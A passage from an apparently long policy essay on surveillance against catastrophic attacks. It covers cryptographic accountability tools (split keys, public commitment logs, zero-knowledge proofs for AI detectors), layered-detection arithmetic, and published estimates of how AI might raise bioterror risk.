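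Requiring all five signatures would protect better against abuse but could cause dangerous delays. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. It would make sense to require more signatures for adding a new category of threat than for opening an urgent case in an existing one.

Split keys show only that enough holders approved the change, not that they understood it or acted freely. They also do nothing about a second copy of the data stored elsewhere.

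### Public logs of secret orders

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, estimated that American magistrates issued about 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006. Many stay sealed long after the investigation has ended because nobody asks the court to unseal them.

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a public log that would reveal the existence of secret surveillance orders without revealing their contents. When a judge signs an order, the court publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from the order and a random number. Nobody can feasibly work out the order from the string, and the judge can't later substitute a different order that matches it. The police and the phone company add their own commitments when they request and hand over data. After the secrecy period ends, the court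 publishes the order and anyone can check it against the log.

The judges can also use secure multiparty computation to publish totals, such as how many orders they issued in a year, without disclosing the details of any one case.

A log like this can prove that an order existed on a certain date and hasn't been altered since. It also reveals forgotten orders, because an envelope that should have been opened in 2028 will still be there in 2035. It can't prove that the judge was right to sign. It would also miss unlogged searches, like those made with the FBI's filtering tool, unless the software couldn't run without a log entry.

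### Proving that a rule was followed

Publishing the exact rules of a threat detector would help plotters avoid it, but people have little reason to trust rules they can't see. A zero-knowledge proof is a partial solution because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben has excellent evidence that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

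Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed using such proofs to check decisions made by government software. (Felten is the same computer scientist whom Trump later dismissed from the Oversight Board.) They wanted to establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. In a threat detector it might work like this:

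1. The agency publishes a commitment to its rule before examining anyone.
2. It commits to the data it holds on each person.
3. When the software flags someone, the agency produces a proof that the committed rule, applied to that person's committed data, gives this result.
4. An inspector checks the proof without seeing the rule or the data. If there is a dispute, a judge can order the agency to open both.

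With this method, an official couldn't quietly add a journalist to the list of flagged people, because no valid proof would exist for her. The official would have to falsify her data or change the rule, and changing the rule would require a new public commitment.

These proofs are slow for large AI models, but the agency needs one only for each flag. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reported proving that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. The proof took under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. At that speed, about ten processors could prove 1,000 flags a day.

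Deciding what to prove is harder. An inspector can read a short list of chemicals and quantities and decide whether it is an acceptable rule. If the rule is a large neural network, the proof shows that the agency ran the approved network, but nobody can state mathematically that the network flags only mass murderers. Every proof would still be valid even if the network treated members of one religion more harshly.

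Proofs about one system also can't show that an agency isn't using another. Civil-society groups opposing a quick renewal of Section 702 want Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data from commercial brokers, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Even with perfect proofs about its sealed AI, an agency could buy location records and learn much of what the AI withholds.

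### When the government changes the rule

All these safeguards enforce whatever rule has been approved. If a parliament votes to add illegal strikes to the list of threats, the key holders can lawfully approve the change, the log will record it, and the proofs will show that the AI is following the law by looking for them.

A company that supplies the technology might still refuse. In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

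The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

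The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This makes it harder for suppliers to keep surveillance narrow, because a supplier that can't influence its product after delivery can't enforce its terms. The government can also buy from a competitor or run an open-weight model. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public, which a secret change to a secret programme would not have done.

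People can also reasonably object to giving companies this power, because voters can't remove a chief executive, and one who can veto mass surveillance might also veto a search for a pathogen. In any case, the law can often compel a supplier to help. The Congressional Research Service explains that a company can challenge a Section 702 directive before the surveillance court, but the court can hold the company in contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply. When Yahoo resisted an earlier version of Section 702 in 2008, the government sought a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo gave in.

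Limits on what a system can collect are harder to undo. After Google moved its users' location histories onto their phones, it could no longer search those histories to answer geofence warrants, however a court ruled. A new government could order companies to store the data again, but this would take time, cost money and be hard to hide. The companies also couldn't recover data from the years when they weren't storing it.

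### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen asked whether anyone could design surveillance that enhances liberty. He used the term "provably beneficial surveillance" for a system that suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people have today. By "provable" he meant very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

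Nielsen was extremely hesitant about Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon and did not offer a design of his own, but he was optimistic because so few safeguards have been tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He was also surprised that the NSA and technology companies such as Apple had apparently hurt so few people, even though they hold far more personal information than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ever did.

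Nielsen is probably right that better designs exist. Split keys and zero-knowledge proofs are good examples of the safeguards he had in mind, and hardly any surveillance agency uses them. His comparison with the Stasi is less reassuring, because Apple can't arrest anyone and the NSA works in a country with courts, elections and a free press. Those institutions may have done more to limit visible harm than the design of the surveillance has, and a government hostile to them would inherit the same data.

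Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that giving states such power would probably do more harm than good, even if Bostrom is right about dangerous technology. A government that can watch everyone can stay rich and powerful without using that ability to stop pandemics, and might even cause a disaster to keep its position. Tabarrok preferred defences such as vaccines and protective equipment. The economist Bryan Caplan had warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that new technology could make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

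Tabarrok's preference for vaccines doesn't fully answer Bostrom, who was concerned with technologies that would devastate civilisation despite ordinary defences. Tabarrok's point about governments is stronger. A monitoring system might have to last as long as the dangerous technology does, which could be forever. If a government willing to abuse the system has a 1 per cent chance of taking power each year, the chance that this happens within 50 years is about 39 per cent. Safeguards that work only under decent governments wouldn't protect people from such a government.

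AI makes this worse by removing a practical limit on repression. In 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. A dictator who took over an AI that already read everyone's messages would need far fewer people, so there would be fewer who might refuse an order or warn a victim.

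## How much of the threat would narrow monitoring miss, and would total observation catch it?

Total observation is so open to abuse that it could be worth having only if it stopped many plots that narrower methods miss. Narrower methods depend on particular traces. A supplier may notice a strange order, a friend may hear a threat, or an AI company may see a request for help. A plotter who leaves no such trace will evade these methods, and perhaps also a system that reads everyone's messages.

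### Which plots leave traces

How visible a plot is depends mainly on how many people take part, whether they need rare materials, how long they prepare, and whether they use services that somebody monitors.

| Plot | Methods most likely to find it | Would reading everyone's messages add much? |
|---|---|---|
| A group that needs rare materials, such as enriched uranium | Material controls, informants, surveillance of known suspects | Some, but several other methods already apply |
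| A group that uses common materials | Tips, informants, tracing a known member's contacts | Yes, if members write to one another about the plan |
| One person who has to buy something rare or ask an AI service for help | Checks by sellers, DNA screening, monitoring by the AI company | Little, unless he also confides in someone |
| An insider who already has the material | Colleagues, entry logs, medical checks | Little |
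| One person who uses common tools and tells nobody | Almost none before the attack | No, because there is nothing to read |

Accomplices seem to make a plot much easier to detect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) brings together several studies of terrorists who acted alone. In one, American lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for groups. These averages leave out anyone the police never caught, and it is unclear how much the lone terrorists did during those years.

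Even people who act alone often reveal something of their intentions beforehand. Two of the studies found that 21 and 26 per cent of lone attackers disclosed specific details or intentions, while a third study, using a broader definition, found some kind of leakage in 76 per cent of cases. Researchers found no leakage in the remaining quarter or so.

Insiders may not need accomplices or suppliers, as the anthrax letters suggest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct danger because they can bypass the identity checks, authorisation and monitoring that would stop an outsider.

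Long preparation gives other people more time to notice a plot and the plotter more time to lose interest. A plotter with a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month has a 46 per cent chance of being discovered over a year, but only 14 per cent over three months. Righetti estimates that, of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort, about 32 per cent would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. If a new tool cut the work from a year to three months, about 27 of every 100 people who put in that first month would finish undetected, instead of four.

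### A model with several layers

Suppose that several methods operate at once and that each has a fixed chance of detecting a plot. If their failures are independent, then:

undetected attempts = number of attempts × miss rate of layer 1 × miss rate of layer 2 × …

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for catastrophic plots. Suppose there are 20 attempts, and that tips and informants detect 70 per cent of them, controls on materials 60 per cent, and monitored AI services 50 per cent. The expected number that go undetected is 20 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.2. A fourth layer that reads everyone's messages and detects half of the remaining plots would reduce this to 0.6.

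In practice, detection methods are unlikely to fail independently. A plotter who tells nobody evades informants, worried friends and software that reads messages all at once. Skill may have a similar effect. Righetti's reviewers pointed out that someone who can make a virus is probably also better than most people at avoiding detection, so he raised his estimate of how often such a person would overcome the practical obstacles.

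Suppose that five of the 20 plotters work alone, use common tools and tell nobody, and that all three narrow layers miss them. If the average detection rates across all 20 are still 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the rates must be higher for the other 15. Together, the layers then catch nearly all of those 15, but about 5.1 plotters still get through.

| System | Expected number undetected if failures are independent | Expected number undetected if five plotters evade every narrow layer |
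|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 20 | 20 |
| Three narrow layers | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Three narrow layers, plus reading all messages | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Three narrow layers, plus total observation that catches 95 per cent of the rest | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Testing each layer separately would give the same detection rates in both columns. But in the second column, over four times as many plotters get through the narrow layers, and reading all messages hardly helps, because the five who remain send no messages about the plan.

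Five such plotters may be too many. Someone who tells nobody may still have to order DNA or ask a chatbot for help, which is a good reason to choose layers that detect different things.

### Would watching everyone be enough?

Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, put forward an argument for universal surveillance and asked readers what they thought of it:

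1. Humanity will keep discovering weapons of enormous power, and small groups or individuals will eventually be able to get them.
2. If many groups have such weapons, somebody is almost certain to use one.
3. It is unrealistic to expect to prevent this completely without mass surveillance, though the surveillance could be "minimally invasive".

Leong used "minimally invasive" to mean that the system would ignore everything except threats above a certain scale. It would still watch people broadly but report only those threats, much like Drexler's sealed AI.

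Even if the first two steps are right, they don't establish the third. A system that reads all messages is already mass surveillance, and in the model it barely improves the chance of detecting silent plotters. To see them, a government would need cameras like those in Bostrom's freedom tags.

Total observation might catch many of them, but the 95 per cent in the table is a generous guess. A camera can show someone growing a virus without showing whether he wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. An insider would be especially hard to recognise, because his preparations may look like his normal work. The software might also fail to recognise a weapon that nobody had thought of. Even if it recognised a weapon, the police might not arrive in time to stop someone who could build it in an afternoon.

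Leong and Bostrom have a point about the limits of narrow monitoring. If a weapon needs no rare materials, no helpers and little time, narrow methods are unlikely to find the person making it. Their argument is much weaker for weapons that still need a supplier or a team.

Whether the narrow layers are good enough also depends on how many people each attack would kill. If every successful attack kills 10,000 people, the 20 attempts would kill 200,000 without monitoring. Three independent layers would cut the expected deaths to 12,000, and reading everyone's messages would save another 6,000 people. If five plotters evade every narrow layer, reading everyone's messages would save only about 300. On these figures, many people would accept the narrow layers and reject the universal one, even though attacks would still happen.

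### When one success is too many

If a single attack could end civilisation, the important figure is the chance that at least one gets through. With three independent layers that each face all 20 attempts, that chance is about 71 per cent. Adding the fourth layer lowers it to 46 per cent, which is still far too high.

Total observation has the same problem over a long enough period. If it missed only one attempt in 1,000, far better than any surveillance system is known to do, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed would still be about 63 per cent. To keep that chance down to 1 per cent, the system could miss only about one attempt in 100,000.

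Neither narrow monitoring nor total observation would therefore be enough if such attempts were common. If only one person in a century made a serious attempt, a system that stopped nine in ten would leave a 10 per cent risk of civilisation ending in that century. That is still far too high, but much better than having no defence. So the number of attempts may matter more than the choice between two good systems.

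### How many people would try, and how many could?

Sceptics doubt that the number is large or growing. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups could do more damage than before. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Hanson also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors but found none. Sandberg observed that the most destructive weapons need large support teams.

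This is reasonable evidence about guns and bombs, but weaker evidence about a contagious virus, which would keep spreading after its maker released it.

Motives also limit the danger. Many terrorists want attention for a cause, and a virus could kill their own supporters. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and that biological attacks by terrorists killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019. But public records miss some attempts. Several experts told him that the number of people in the United States who intend to use the poison ricin could be more than 30 times the number in public reports.

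Righetti's model covers attackers working alone or in groups of up to five who make a virus to start an epidemic. It begins with about 150,000 people who have doctorates in laboratory biology and enough money, and about 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He guesses that 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second could make a known virus if they tried. He then allows for practical obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police, and adds people without these qualifications. He estimates that about 89,000 people could do it today, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000.

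Hardly any of the people capable of such an attack would want to carry one out. Righetti estimates that about three in ten million of the biologists would try in a given year, and a smaller share of everyone else. He puts the overall chance of such an attack at 1 per cent a year, and the chance of one that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.15 per cent. Even if one in a million of the 89,000 capable people were willing, which is roughly in line with Bostrom's guess, the expected number of willing people among them would be only 0.09.

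These estimates support the sceptics' view of the present, but they leave out larger groups, insiders with stolen pathogens and every other kind of weapon. They are also very uncertain, since Righetti puts the yearly chance of an attack at anywhere from 0.1 to 8 per cent.

Another way to reduce the number of attempts is to reduce the number of people who want to make one. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of the people who might want to destroy civilisation. He recommends deradicalisation and warns that expanded surveillance could radicalise people too. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is still a hypothesis. But if universal surveillance doubled the number of attempts, it would have to halve the share that succeed just to keep the number of successes the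 same.

As Bostrom argued, halving the number of willing attackers would do little against a weapon that anyone could make. But if capable attackers are as rare as Righetti estimates, it would roughly halve the risk.

### How far AI raises the number

Righetti also considered a future AI that could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. He assumed it would raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus from 1 to 11 per cent. On that assumption, the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent if nobody added new safeguards. Six experts who reviewed his work gave lower median estimates, with the number of capable people rising from 75,000 to 350,000. They had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have influenced their answers.

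*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey, also found that experts expected AI to raise the risk. The median estimate from its 46 experts was a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that AI will probably increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, though with less confidence that attacks will become more severe.

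Experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off, and the other half only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant, though the AI group tended to get further through the steps.

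Incorrect advice from AI models, and not just a lack of practical experience, may explain why the models didn't improve novices' results in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found evidence for this in the records of one task, which involved joining pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 ended up using the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 succeeded at the hands-on work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes these models made.

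The trial therefore probably understates how much current models can help a novice, but it doesn't show by how much. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks were digital. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. AI may well have already increased the number of capable people, but Righetti's figure of 981,000 still comes from a scenario rather than a count.

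Monitored AI services may expose some of these people. Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting several kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases of research that could help weapons development, and banned accounts. These cases show that monitoring can find suspicious work, but not that the users were planning an attack. They also don't show how many people the company missed, or how many used models that nobody monitors.

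### Making attacks less harmful

Vaccines, clean air and secure software can reduce the damage from an attack without anyone finding the attacker first, so they work just as well against someone who tells nobody about the plan.

Righetti estimates that a released virus has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. Each release therefore causes about 500,000 expected deaths. If better defences halved both the chance of an epidemic and its death toll, that figure would fall to 125,000. A monitoring system would have to stop three-quarters of all releases to achieve the same reduction.

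Air filtration can help a great deal because epidemics grow by multiplication. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others, and filters prevent 40 per cent of infections. Each person then infects only 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 35 new cases instead of nearly 5,800. The same filters would not stop a virus that spreads twice as easily, since each person would still infect 1.8 others. They would also do little to prevent infections outdoors.

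Vaccines can prevent infection or make it less deadly, but someone has to develop, manufacture and distribute them in time. Many countries stockpile smallpox vaccine, which Righetti thinks lowers the risk from smallpox somewhat. For a new virus, millions of people could die before a vaccine reaches them. AI may shorten that delay. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers used protein models to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the Covid pandemic.

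Secure software has a similar advantage, because fixing a flaw protects a device from everyone who might exploit it. The malware Mirai spread largely by trying common factory-set passwords. Manufacturers could have blocked that method by giving every device its own password, without monitoring anyone. But old devices often go unpatched, and attackers look for new flaws.

These defences don't require anyone to read private messages, and most are useful even if no attack comes, because filters and vaccines also protect people from natural diseases and secure software stops ordinary criminals. They would be a much better first investment than reading everyone's messages, at least against viruses and cyberattacks. But vaccines and filters wouldn't protect a city from a nuclear bomb. If ordinary people could ever make one at home, the case for watching everyone would be much harder to dismiss.
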